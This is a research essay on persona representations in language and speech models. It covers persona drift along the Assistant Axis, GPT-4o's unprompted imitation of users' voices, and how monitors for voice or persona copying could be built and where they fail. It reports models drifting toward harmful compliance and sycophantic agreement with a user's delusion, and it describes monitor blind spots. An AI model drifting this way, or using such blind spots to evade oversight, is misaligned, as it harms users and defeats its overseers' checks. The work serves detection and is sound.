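A role marker shows which messages belong to the model but not what character it presents in them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps the personas of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. It did so under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers per character. It also answered the questions as its ordinary self.

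Another language model checked whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that weren't. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the remaining answers to get a vector for each character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default persona and the average character:

axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played characters)

They also ran a principal component analysis on the character vectors alone. The direction along which the characters differed most was similar to the axis, and it ordered the characters nearly the same way in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the edge, next to the reviewers and consultants. How closely a character resembles the Assistant is therefore the main way these personas differ inside the models, at least for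 this list of characters.

Steering along the axis changes how readily a model departs from its usual identity. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, its reply was that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, its reply was that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

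The axis seems to build on something models learn before they are trained as assistants. When researchers steered models along the axis before that training, the models more often described themselves as having supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the evidence from Claude, whose emotion vectors also seem to come from learning to predict human writing.

To see which conversations move a model along the axis, the researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed within their usual range in coding and writing help, but moved well away from the Assistant end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

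A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the message it had just received, although the paper's term for this movement, "persona drift", suggests a gradual build-up. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of insider information and moved back towards the Assistant after the user asked ordinary how-to questions. Some apparent drift may therefore come from users whose messages become steadily more personal or strange. This effect is hard to separate from gradual drift in the model itself, because each user message also responds to what the model said before.

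The further a first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant. The researchers reduced harmful answers by keeping the vectors from moving too far along the axis, a method they call activation capping.

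The axis measures a model's distance from its default persona, not its closeness to the user's. The two can change together, as in one conversation where Qwen moved away from the Assistant end while coming to agree with a user who became convinced that they were discovering a new kind of AI consciousness. But a model that picked up a calm consultant's manner from the user might hardly move along the axis, because consultants are already close to the Assistant. Detecting that copying would require a vector for the user's own persona.

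Lu's team lists other limits. AI models simulated most of the users, the three models studied were not the most capable available, and parts of the Assistant persona may not lie along any single direction.

### Played characters and story characters

When a model plays a ghost, the ghost might replace the Assistant, or it might be added to an Assistant that is still there. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding that favours the second option. The study used a direction for the Assistant's preferences between tasks to steer a model while it played each of six personas. On average, the model chose a task about 5% of the time when steered strongly against it and about 95% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The personas apparently share the Assistant's machinery for making choices, although they don't all have the same preferences. On open-ended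 questions, the same steering seemed to make an evil persona more evil.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for the shared parts with sparse autoencoders. They used Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers, and examined layers 9, 17 and 22. The model produced 42,500 short texts in three settings:

- As the Assistant, it replied to messages in which users expressed one of 25 emotions.
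- In roleplay, it replied to similar messages as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy.
- In the story setting, it wrote about a character who felt one of the emotions.

The researchers read the features at the five tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's, at the word "you" in the user's message, and at the word "I" in the model's reply. These are sensible places to look for information about who is speaking, but the researchers could have missed a feature that is active only in the middle of a sentence.

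Tens of thousands of features were active at these positions, so the researchers filtered them. A feature had to be active in at least 40% of the texts, or 60% for the pronouns, and clearly more common in some settings than in others. Features at the turn boundary also had to stay active when the instructions were reworded, which ruled out those that only responded to a phrase like "You are". Finally, the researchers steered with each remaining feature and kept it only if another language model detected a consistent effect on the output. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

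Strengthening fifteen of these features made the output more like the Assistant. Some made characters call themselves an AI, and others made them offer help or comfort the user. The features for habits such as offering help were active in an average of 82% of the Assistant texts and 57% of the roleplay texts. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in nearly every reply, including Poppy's. With one exception, the features for Assistant habits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories.

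Danilov's team concludes that personas the model plays keep a core of the Assistant and add to it, while story characters lack this core. The personas became more distinct in deeper layers, as features for traits such as teaching or childlike speech appeared.

I think the roleplay half of that conclusion is sounder than the story half.

A character in a story has no user to comfort or offer help to, so there is no reason to expect features for those habits to be active there. A fairer comparison would put the same character in both settings, such as Poppy answering a user and Poppy appearing in a story, but the study used different characters.

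The "core" is also based on few features, and only two of the fifteen were at the deepest layer. But none of the random directions the researchers tried made the output more like the Assistant. The main results also held in Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained autoencoders.

The researchers also found features that were active in most roleplay and story texts but rarely in the Assistant's replies. Strengthening them made the writing more vivid and theatrical, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing them brought back the Assistant's usual manner. One such feature was active in 4.3% of Assistant texts overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress and 16% of those where the user expressed anger.

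In a small test of ten-turn conversations, when the user was emotional, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of roleplay by the fourth turn. Neither model entered it in neutral conversations. This fits the drift that Lu's team saw in therapy-like conversations, and it suggests that a user's emotion can move a model away from its default persona even without a request to roleplay.

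### What carries over to speech

In a text chat, a header before each message shows whose it is, and every token belongs to exactly one participant. An audio language model that answers in turns can use the same headers, with the user's recording inside the user's message. The marker that Li's team found could therefore exist in such a model too, though not necessarily. Qwen3.8-27B has the marker, but two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture don't, so it seems to depend on training.

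Moshi has no headers, but each token's position shows whether it belongs to the model or the user, however similar their voices become. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models* that a probe on the first layer could detect almost perfectly whether the model was speaking. They point out that the input already contains this information, so the model doesn't need to infer it.

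However, the distinction between present and other speaker is hard to apply to two streams. Only one participant writes at a time in a text chat, but both can talk at once in Moshi, and the network combines their tokens into a single vector. If it used one direction for the anger of whoever is speaking, and an angry user talked over a calm assistant, it would be unclear whose anger the vector represented. The middle layers of PersonaPlex predict the words of whoever is speaking, which resembles the pattern in Claude, but that result concerns words, not emotions.

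Both voices can also share one stream. *SpokenUS* (2026) describes a system that puts written role headers around the audio tokens of each turn, much like a text chat. Without such headers, the model can tell the speakers apart only by timbre, words and timing, and it would lose timbre as a cue if the assistant copied its user's voice. Nobody seems to have tested how much losing that cue would matter.

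No one appears to have published a measurement of a persona direction in a speech model either, whether an equivalent of the Assistant Axis or a vector for a particular character. *RoleBreak* (2026) uses 310 characters to test whether spoken-dialogue models stay in character over long conversations, but it evaluates the models' behaviour, not their internal vectors.

The closest thing to a persona direction is the "initiative vector" that Chen's team found in PersonaPlex and two versions of Moshi. From moments when the model was silent, they took the average vector for those where it began speaking within 800 milliseconds and subtracted the average for those where it stayed silent. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction changed the share of time the model spoke from 21–30% without steering to 6–12% at one extreme and 42–61% at the other. Being eager or reserved is part of a persona,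 but a model can talk more without changing its opinions, its manner or how it describes itself.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) fed real recordings of emotional speech into the stream that carries Moshi's own speech, as though Moshi were producing them, and recorded its internal vectors. A probe tested on new speakers identified which of five emotions was expressed with up to 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Steering worked well only for sadness. Attempts to make Moshi sound angry or surprised mostly made it sound happy. About a third of the similarity between the emotion directions came from using the same speakers for each emotion, so the directions also carry some information about the voice.

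Kuli's method could be extended to repeat, in a speech model, the test done on Claude. Researchers could play the same angry recording once in Moshi's own stream and once in its user stream, then compare the anger directions. Because the voice and words would be identical, any difference would come from the speaker's role. If the directions matched, Moshi would be representing anger the same way regardless of whose it is, and a user's anger could more easily affect the model's own speech.

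## Why does a model sometimes speak in the wrong voice?

In the best-known case of a speech model using the wrong voice, GPT-4o imitated its users, but OpenAI published only a few sentences and one recording about it. Two later models, PersonaPlex and Qwen3-Omni, show more clearly how a model's voice depends on its context.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-4o

In its GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reports "rare instances" during testing when the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In a recording of one instance, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

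The card doesn't give a rate, a number of cases or the version of the model involved. The version matters because more than 100 outside testers worked on a series of versions between March and June 2024, and the earliest had fewer safeguards. It is also unclear whether the model had taken the tester's role and was saying what the tester might have said next, or was continuing its own answer with only the voice changed.

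In a footnote, OpenAI links some of the cases to short, often inaudible messages from users who cough or are somewhere noisy, such as in a car. It adds that spoken conversations need more turns than typed ones, and that their turns are more often cut off or malformed.

TechRadar's *It's not an echo* says that noisy input triggers the imitation. OpenAI reported only a correlation, and only for some cases. Its card doesn't explain why noise would lead the model to imitate the user's voice in particular.

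OpenAI addressed this by training the model on preset voices, which it created with voice actors. A system message, which the user doesn't hear, contains a sample of the chosen voice. In the later stages of training, all the example answers used the voice from that sample, so the training data included many conversations in which the correct answer was in a different voice from the user's.

OpenAI's training should teach GPT-4o to take its voice from the system message and not from the user. OpenAI doesn't report how often the model imitated users before and after this training, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The GPT-4o System Card still lists unintentional imitation as a weakness, and the product uses a separate classifier to end the conversation if the voice is wrong.

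### Newer voice models

In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, as the default for voice conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers examined the model without its system-level safeguards and found voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". This probably means the model behaved acceptably when testers asked it to copy a voice. The card doesn't mention unprompted imitation of the user. Its numerical tests cover unsafe content, such as sexual material, but not the sound of the model's voice.

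OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) mentions predefined voices and safeguards against imitating real people, but doesn't explain how the safeguards work. Two months later, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* announced custom voices for developers, so the model can evidently speak in more voices than ChatGPT offers. GPT-Live may have stopped imitating its users, but these documents are weak evidence of that.

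### How continuing audio could lead to copying the user

OpenAI's card does not give a mechanism, but how such models learn suggests a likely one. The account below is an inference that no published experiment on GPT-4o confirms.

GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning it produces each new token from the tokens before it. A voice in a recording usually continues from one moment to the next, so a model learning to predict audio does better if it matches the voice it has just received. It can do this even if the voice wasn't in its training data, because the context contains a sample.

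In recorded conversations, the voice also changes when another person starts to speak. To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate who will speak and how that person will sound:

P(token) = P(assistant speaks) · P(token | assistant's voice) + P(user speaks) · P(token | user's voice)

The model doesn't have to calculate these terms separately, but its predictions should behave roughly as if it did. Training on preset voices makes the second term small during the assistant's turn. This training doesn't push the model to lose its ability to continue the user's voice, because the model uses the same ability to match the voice sample in the system message.

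Suppose the user's turn ends mid-sentence. In an ordinary recording, the most likely next sound is the rest of the sentence in the same voice. ChatGPT's older voice mode could easily cut a user's turn short in this way. OpenAI explained when it launched GPT-Live that the older system detected the end of a turn by silence and could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the pattern in the footnote. Suppose the model starts in the user's voice after 1 in 10,000 normal questions, but after 1 in 100 coughs or cut-off sentences. If 2% of user turns are coughs or cut-off sentences, 10,000 turns would produce about one imitation after a normal question and two after a cough or cut-off sentence. Imitation would be rare overall, but about two thirds of it would follow that 2% of turns.

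The mistake could also sustain itself. Once the assistant's turn contains a few tokens in the user's voice, those tokens are the most recent sample of the assistant's voice. The tendency that normally keeps the preset voice steady would then keep the wrong voice going.

There is good evidence that a speech model can copy a voice just by continuing a recording of it. The *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech synthesiser that can copy a voice in two ways. In the first, the user's input includes a reference recording for the model to imitate. In the second, the researchers place the recording at the start of the assistant's speech and its transcript before the requested text, and the model continues from there. With the second method, a version with 1.7 billion parameters got the highest speaker similarity of the open models compared.

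However, that recording was already in the assistant's part of the sequence. GPT-4o would have had to carry a voice across from the user's part, and that step is less certain. Moshi also learned to predict its users' audio, yet it nearly always kept its own voice in the test by Défossez and colleagues. If the mechanism is right, something in the training or the token layout usually prevents the model from speaking in the user's voice.

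A simpler explanation is that damaged input makes the model unstable, and its voice is one of the things that go wrong. Several experiments could tell the two explanations apart:

- Convert the user's side of a recorded conversation to another person's voice. If the model is continuing the user, the wrong voice should change with it. General instability would produce odd voices that don't follow the user's.
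- Cut the same question off at different points and add the same noise each time. Imitation should be more common after a cut in the middle of a sentence than after a complete question.
- Run the same conversations on the model before and after its training on preset voices. The earlier version should imitate users more often.

Imitation is so rare that counting cases would take a huge number of conversations. Researchers could instead record one answer in both the preset voice and the user's voice, feed each version to the model as though the model had spoken it, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each version's tokens. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, scored 512 recordings in much this way for a different purpose, so the method is practical on an open model.

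### The same ability used on purpose

PersonaPlex can take on new voices without any change to Moshi's architecture. The software first plays a voice sample into the model's stream, with padding in place of text. It then supplies a written description of the character, with silence as the audio. Roy and colleagues found that the order of these two parts made no difference. The model continues in the voice of the sample, much as MOSS-TTS does.

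PersonaPlex learned which voice to continue from its training data. Language models wrote about 105,000 customer-service dialogues and 39,000 question-and-answer dialogues, and speech synthesisers turned them into 2,250 hours of audio. The synthesisers copied voices from a collection of more than 26,000 recordings and gave the user and the agent separate voices. The agent's voice always came from the same recording as the voice sample at the start, so copying the user's voice would usually have produced a wrong prediction.

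PersonaPlex scored 0.57 for speaker similarity to the voice samples it received. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.07 and Freeze-Omni scored 0.05, but neither received the samples.

PersonaPlex reached 0.54 with a quarter of the training data, about 560 hours. This fits the idea that Moshi could already continue a voice and mainly had to learn which one to use, but 560 hours might also be enough to learn both from scratch.

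The released version of PersonaPlex scores 0.65. Roy and colleagues attribute this to a new synthesiser that kept each speaker's voice more consistent across the training dialogues. If they are right, a model matches a voice sample more closely in use when the answers in its training data match their samples more closely.

These scores measure how well the model follows its voice sample, and the paper gives no score for similarity to the user's voice. A high average score makes it unlikely that the model often copies the user's voice, but it could hide a few answers where the model does. A direct test would keep the sample the same, change the user's voice, and check whether the model's voice also changes.

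### How fine-tuning changed Qwen3-Omni's voice

A model can also speak in the wrong voice without sounding more like the user. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports that a speech synthesiser sometimes sounds like a different person from one request to the next, even with the same preset voice. The developer used the model through an intermediate service, which may have caused the problem. The Qwen3-Omni case is much better documented.

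Chen wanted to give Qwen3-Omni new voices, which requires converting training recordings into the audio tokens the model uses. Qwen had not released the encoder that does this, but Chen found that it behaves like Mimi, the codec in Moshi. Chen then trained adapters in the Talker, the part of the model that produces speech, to read sentences aloud, using about 23 minutes of speech from each of two women, one Chinese and one English. Chen did not change the Thinker, which writes the answers.

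Chen asked the new model 20 questions in each language, both typed and spoken. It answered in the right voice except when the questions were in spoken English, where the English voice's similarity to its own answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The similarity for the preset voice Aiden, which the training had also changed to sound like the English woman, fell to 0.74. The original model kept Aiden's voice when it heard the same questions, with a similarity of 0.994, so the fine-tuning must have caused the change.

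On Chen's scale, a score of 0.81 means a different voice. It isn't directly comparable with PersonaPlex's 0.57 because the two studies used different speaker networks. The changed answers had a similarity of 0.97 to the Chinese woman's voice. In a repeat with three training runs, 59 of 60 spoken English answers were closer to her voice than to any other training speaker's.

Chen calls this "voice drift", though the term can be misleading because in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026), speaker drift means a gradual change during an utterance. Qwen3-Omni's voice instead depended on whether the question was typed or spoken.

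Chen suspected that the adapters had linked each voice to a language instead of to the setting that selects a speaker. With one speaker per language in the training data, the language alone is enough to predict the voice. Chen tested this by adding more speakers. For spoken English questions, the table shows how similar the models' answers in the original English woman's voice were to her recordings. Real recordings of the same person score 0.95 to 0.97.

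| Speakers per language | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | Standard | Changes to the Chinese woman's voice |
| One woman | Two or four times as long | Still changes |
| One woman, one man | Reading aloud only | Woman's voice changes (0.864), man's doesn't |
| One woman, one man | With spoken questions in the same language | Both voices hold (woman 0.988) |
| Two women, two men | Half as long per speaker | Women's voices change (0.804), men's don't |
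| Two women, two men | Standard length per speaker | All voices hold (woman 0.983) |

The results fit Chen's explanation fairly well. With one woman and one man per language, the model has to use the speaker setting to tell them apart, but it can use language to choose between the two women. With two women per language, language alone isn't enough to choose the right woman, so the model has to learn what the setting means for each speaker. The failure at half the training length suggests that this takes time to learn.

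The women's voices may have changed when the men's didn't because the two groups had different preset voices to revert to, rather than because of gender. The settings for all the women started from a preset called Chelsie, and those for the men started from another, Ethan.

Adding spoken questions to the training helped only under some conditions. When Chen paired questions and answers at random across languages, the English answers switched between the two voices even when the model was reading aloud. With only one speaker per language, adding spoken questions in the same language as the answers made the problem spread to typed questions. Chen recommends training on at least two speakers of each gender per language, each for the full length, or, where that isn't possible, adding spoken questions in the same language.

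A link between voice and language doesn't fully explain the wrong voice, because a spoken English question should then still lead to the English voice. Perhaps the vectors for spoken questions lack whatever cue the adapters learned from English text, so the voice falls back towards Chelsie's. Chen didn't probe the vectors, so this is a guess.

There is also a small chance that the model was copying its user's voice. A preset voice spoke the questions, and Chen's speaker network can barely tell Chelsie from the Chinese woman. If the preset voice was Chelsie's, copying it would look almost the same as switching to the Chinese woman's voice. The fix makes copying less likely, because the voices stayed stable after training that contained no spoken questions and so couldn't have taught the model to ignore the user's voice. Repeating the test with a man's voice asking the questions would settle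 this.

The speaker setting alone did not determine the voice. During training, the model linked the voice to cues in the context that predicted it, and some of these were missing when the questions were spoken. The same could have happened to GPT-4o if coughs and cut-off sentences were rare in the training that taught it to use its preset voices.

The Talker's main network predicts the first of 16 audio tokens in each step, and a smaller network predicts the other 15. In Chen's other experiments, adapters in the main network alone produced the English woman's voice with a similarity of 0.958, compared with 0.88 for adapters in the smaller one. The first token mostly carries the content of the speech, but the smaller network builds on the main network's output, so the main network can probably set the voice before most of the acoustic detail exists.

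## Could a monitor detect that a model is taking on its user's voice or persona?

OpenAI already uses a separate classifier to stop GPT-4o from imitating its users' voices. The classifier checks the model's speech while the model produces it. If the speech doesn't match the preset voice for that conversation, the software blocks the output and ends the conversation. The classifier doesn't need a sample of the user's voice, because any voice other than the preset should trigger it.

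OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every deviation in the test, a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. The test included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which the model had used a voice from its prompt.

The system card doesn't give the number of clips or the share of each kind. It claims that the monitor catches all "meaningful" deviations but doesn't define the word, so a slight shift towards the user's voice may not have counted.

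OpenAI also warns that the classifier disconnects more conversations than necessary when people don't speak English. The one-point gap in precision seems too small to explain that warning, but precision depends on how many real deviations a test contains, so it is a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

Let p be the share of turns in which the model uses the wrong voice, r the share of those turns that the monitor catches, and f the share of normal turns that trigger an alarm. Then

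precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose a monitor catches every deviation and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal turns. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on p:

| Turns with the wrong voice | Real deviations per million turns | False alarms per million turns | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

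The same monitor scores almost perfectly on a balanced test, but when only one turn in 10,000 is a deviation, about ten out of eleven of its flags are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn, a normal conversation of 20 turns would also have a 2% chance of being ended by mistake. To reach a precision of 0.96 at the same deviation rate, the monitor could wrongly flag only about four normal turns in a million.

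OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that imitation is more common after coughs and cut-off sentences. If so, a developer could improve the monitor's precision by making it more sensitive after those inputs and less sensitive elsewhere.

Another option is to make false alarms less disruptive. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI describes these measures for unsafe content. If the system suspected a wrong voice, it could generate the sentence again, which would annoy users much less than ending the conversation.

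### Voices that change gradually

A voice can also change gradually within one utterance. Speaker drift detection looks for this kind of change, whereas ordinary speaker-change software looks for a sudden switch. The method in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* divides an utterance into three segments, computes an embedding for each, and measures the cosine similarity between neighbouring segments. A language model then uses the two scores to decide whether the speaker has changed.

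With wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 90.7% on 128 artificial clips, compared with 61.7% for a fixed threshold of 0.90. Most of the cutoffs listed for the language models were 0.95 or higher, so a higher fixed threshold might have produced much of the gain.

The clips are also a poor match for gradual drift. Half of the 64 "drift" clips switch abruptly to another speaker. The other half fade one recording out while fading another in, so two voices overlap. A model whose own voice slowly changes would sound different.

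A more basic weakness of comparing neighbouring segments is that it can miss gradual drift. If an embedding turns by 15 degrees in the same direction from each segment to the next, neighbouring segments always have a similarity of cos 15° ≈ 0.97, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. After six steps, the embedding has turned by 90 degrees and its similarity to the first segment is zero. Since an assistant has a known voice, a monitor should also compare each segment with that voice.

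In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 90 conversations with each of four models, each planned to last ten minutes. A language model wrote the user's replies to the speech model, and a synthesiser read them aloud. The researchers compared the speech model's voice in each later minute with its voice in the first minute. They also counted how often a speech recogniser's transcript differed from the text the model had generated to be spoken.

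| Model | Similarity, minute 2 | Similarity, minute 6 | Similarity, minute 9 | Word errors, minute 6 | Word errors, minute 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.757 | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.630 | 0.560 | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.370 | 12.0% | 32.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.794 | 0.569 | 9.2% | 53.6% |

In Raon, the voice changed as the speech broke down, so the low similarity may mostly reflect garbled sound. But PersonaPlex had lost about a quarter of its similarity by minute 6, when most of its words were still intelligible. Moshi's figure for minute 9 comes from only 11 conversations, because many others had ended by then or contained too little speech to score.

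PersonaPlex keeps only about the last four minutes of context, which may be part of the reason. If the discarded context includes the voice sample from the start of the session, the model has only its own recent speech and the user's to continue from. Similarity began to fall faster at about four minutes, though it had started to fall earlier.

None of this shows that the models were copying anyone, because Kim's team never compared the models' voices with the user's. Suppose the assistant's original voice has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the user's has (0, 1, 0). Later answers with embeddings (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) are equally far from the original voice, each with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. But the first has a similarity of 0.8 to the user's voice and the second has a similarity of 0, so only the first looks like imitation. To detect imitation, a monitor needs to compare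 each answer with both the assistant's original voice and the user's.

A voice can also drift while the speech stays clear. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a test of that model's speech decoder over four consecutive turns. For voices absent from training, similarity to the intended speaker fell from 0.757 to 0.685, while word errors stayed at about 2%. Similarity hardly changed for voices heard in training (0.785 to 0.778). A monitor tested only on a developer's standard voices could therefore miss drift in custom voices added by customers.

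### Could a monitor give a warning before the model speaks?

An output monitor needs some speech before it can judge a voice. Kim's team discarded pieces shorter than two seconds. A monitor with the same rule would let the user hear two seconds of the wrong voice unless the system delayed playback. OpenAI doesn't say how much speech its classifier needs.

A probe on the model's internal vectors might detect the wrong voice sooner than a check on the audio, because the model computes those vectors before it produces the sound. In Moshi, however, the vector for each step comes only a fraction of a second before its sound. To give a useful early warning, a probe would have to predict from the vectors which voice the model will use several steps later, and nobody has shown that this is possible. Probes for speaker traits also tend to work better on vectors averaged over a second or more, which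 could use up much of the time gained.

There is good evidence that those vectors contain information about at least the user's voice. Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, trained a speaker-verification network on the vectors of two full-duplex models and tested it on new speakers. With vectors averaged over all of Moshi's layers, the equal error rate was 6.4%. For individual layers, it was 7.3% at the first, 5.6% halfway through and 6.4% at the last.

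The other model, SALM-Duplex, normally uses an encoder pretrained for speech recognition, and its error rate was 28.5%. Replacing that encoder with one designed to preserve enough detail to rebuild the sound lowered the error rate to 11.2%. An encoder that discards more of the voice gives the model less to copy, but also leaves less information about the voice for an internal monitor to use.

The speakers were audiobook readers from LibriSpeech, so some of Moshi's low error rate may come from differences between their microphones. Even a perfect error rate would not show that the probe can detect imitation, because the user's identity is readable while Moshi is behaving normally. A monitor has to distinguish the voice in the model's input from the voice the model is about to produce.

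### Reading a persona from the vectors

A voice classifier would miss a copied persona, but persona vectors offer a possible way to detect it. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and the difference between its average vectors for the two sets of answers gives a direction v for the trait. To read the trait later, they take a new vector h and compute its projection:

score = h · v

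If v = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (5, 0) scores 3 and (5, 5) scores 7, so the second shows more of the trait.

*Persona Matters* (2026) used five versions of each instruction and kept an answer only if GPT-4.1-mini scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. Lu and colleagues used a similar method to build vectors for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". A monitor with that many vectors could check whether the model's trait profile was moving closer to the user's.

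A monitor's timing matters as much as the traits it covers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes scores averaged over the words of a response, which can confirm that a trait is present but can't warn of it in advance. To give a warning, the monitor has to read the vector at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins.

The interface in *Neural Transparency* (2025) reads trait scores from a system prompt before the model answers. To test these scores, the researchers had a language model write five prompts calling for each trait at each of five levels of strength. The scores rose roughly in line with the requested level.

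This is only limited support for a monitor, because the test compared the scores with the prompts and not with the model's later answers. The prompts also asked for a trait. A model that picks up its user's hostility over a long call has no such instruction, so the signal may be weaker.

Some traits are much easier to detect than others. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a direction for impoliteness separated contemptuous answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A reversed direction for sycophancy separated answers that pushed back against the user from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.57.

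The sycophancy result suggests that a monitor could miss a copied persona, because agreeing with the user's opinions is one of its most likely forms. A monitor might detect that a bank's assistant had become rude but miss that it now agreed with the user that all banks are thieves. The result may partly reflect the labels, though, since an answer may contain no pushback because the user was right.

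A monitor may also need recalibrating whenever the developer retrains the model. The same paper describes a fine-tuned model whose answers had shifted along the Assistant Axis by about 0.06 standard deviations when run through the original network, but by about 0.63 when run through the fine-tuned one. A threshold set on the original network could therefore produce many more or many fewer alarms on the fine-tuned one.

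*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), and a language model judged how strongly each answer showed them. Representing a trait as a single direction is also a simplification. All of this work used text models, not speech models.

Reading the transcript is a simpler alternative to monitoring the model's internals. *CharDuplex* (2026), which trains a full-duplex model to stay in character, focuses on the content of the model's replies and scores them on a role-playing benchmark. An internal monitor is worth the extra complexity only if it catches persona changes earlier than a transcript check does, or catches changes that the check misses.

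The transcript should come from the audio, not the model's text output. In one of Kim's conversations, Raon's text output contained a promise to "confirm with Sarah", but the recogniser transcribed the audio as "Al can use Sparta the base expense."

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an internal monitor can detect a speech model imitating its user. Kuzmin's work comes closest, but it asks whether the user is identifiable, not whether the model has started to sound or behave like them. A direct test would need examples of each kind of imitation, along with cases that could fool a monitor:

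| Case | Model's voice | Model's persona | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | Its own | Its own | No alarm |
| Copied voice | User's | Its own | Voice alarm |
| Copied persona | Its own | User's | Persona alarm |
| Both copied | User's | User's | Both alarms |
| Unrelated drift | A third voice | Its own | Wrong voice, but no imitation |
| Similar speakers | Its own, which resembles the user's | Its own, which resembles the user's | No alarm |

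Natural examples of a model imitating its user may be too rare to collect, so researchers could fine-tune an open model, such as PersonaPlex, to do this in some conversations. They would label the voice using speaker embeddings and human listeners, and the persona by having people read transcripts. Trained imitation might look different inside the model from spontaneous imitation, so the final test should include any spontaneous cases the researchers can find. Kim's recordings, up to 60 hours in total, would be an easy place to look, since the simulated user's voice is also available.

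The researchers would then train one set of probes on vectors from when the user speaks, to estimate the user's voice and traits. They would train another set on vectors from just before and during the model's speech, to estimate what the model is about to produce. In Moshi, both streams feed into the same vector at each step, so the researchers would also have to test the probes when the user and the model talk at once. Replacing the real user's profile with a stranger's should make the imitation alarms disappear. If the alarms persist, the probes are detecting something else, such as general instability.

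An internal monitor should be tested against an output-only monitor on the same conversations. The output-only monitor would compare the first one, two or three seconds of the model's speech with the assistant's and the user's voices, and use a text classifier to check the transcript for copied traits. The two monitors should be compared at equal false-alarm rates, because the internal monitor could otherwise seem better merely by raising more alarms. A second baseline should receive only simple facts about the input, such as its length and noise level, because a probe might learn to detect something that accompanies imitation, such as a cough, instead of imitation itself.

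The final test must use speakers who are absent from training, and each should record on several microphones. At least one language should also be new. Some of the assistant's voices should be new too, given what happened with unfamiliar voices in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat*.

Measuring false alarms would take far more data than measuring detection. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n independent normal turns, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. About 3,000 turns without a false alarm would therefore establish a rate below 0.1%. Establishing the rate of four per million that the base-rate example requires would take roughly 700,000.

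### The privacy cost

A monitor that checks whether a model is imitating its user has to encode the user's voice, which creates a voiceprint that someone could use to recognise the same person in another recording. OpenAI's classifier avoids this by comparing the output only with approved voices. That may be the better choice for many products, because any unapproved voice is a fault, whether or not it is the user's.

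Kuzmin and colleagues interpret European data protection law to mean that identifiable speaker information inside a model is a compliance risk even if nobody extracts it. A monitor would add to the practical risk because it turns information spread across the model's vectors into a compact voiceprint that is easy to store and search. A developer could limit this risk by keeping the voiceprint in memory only during the call and logging only the similarity score.

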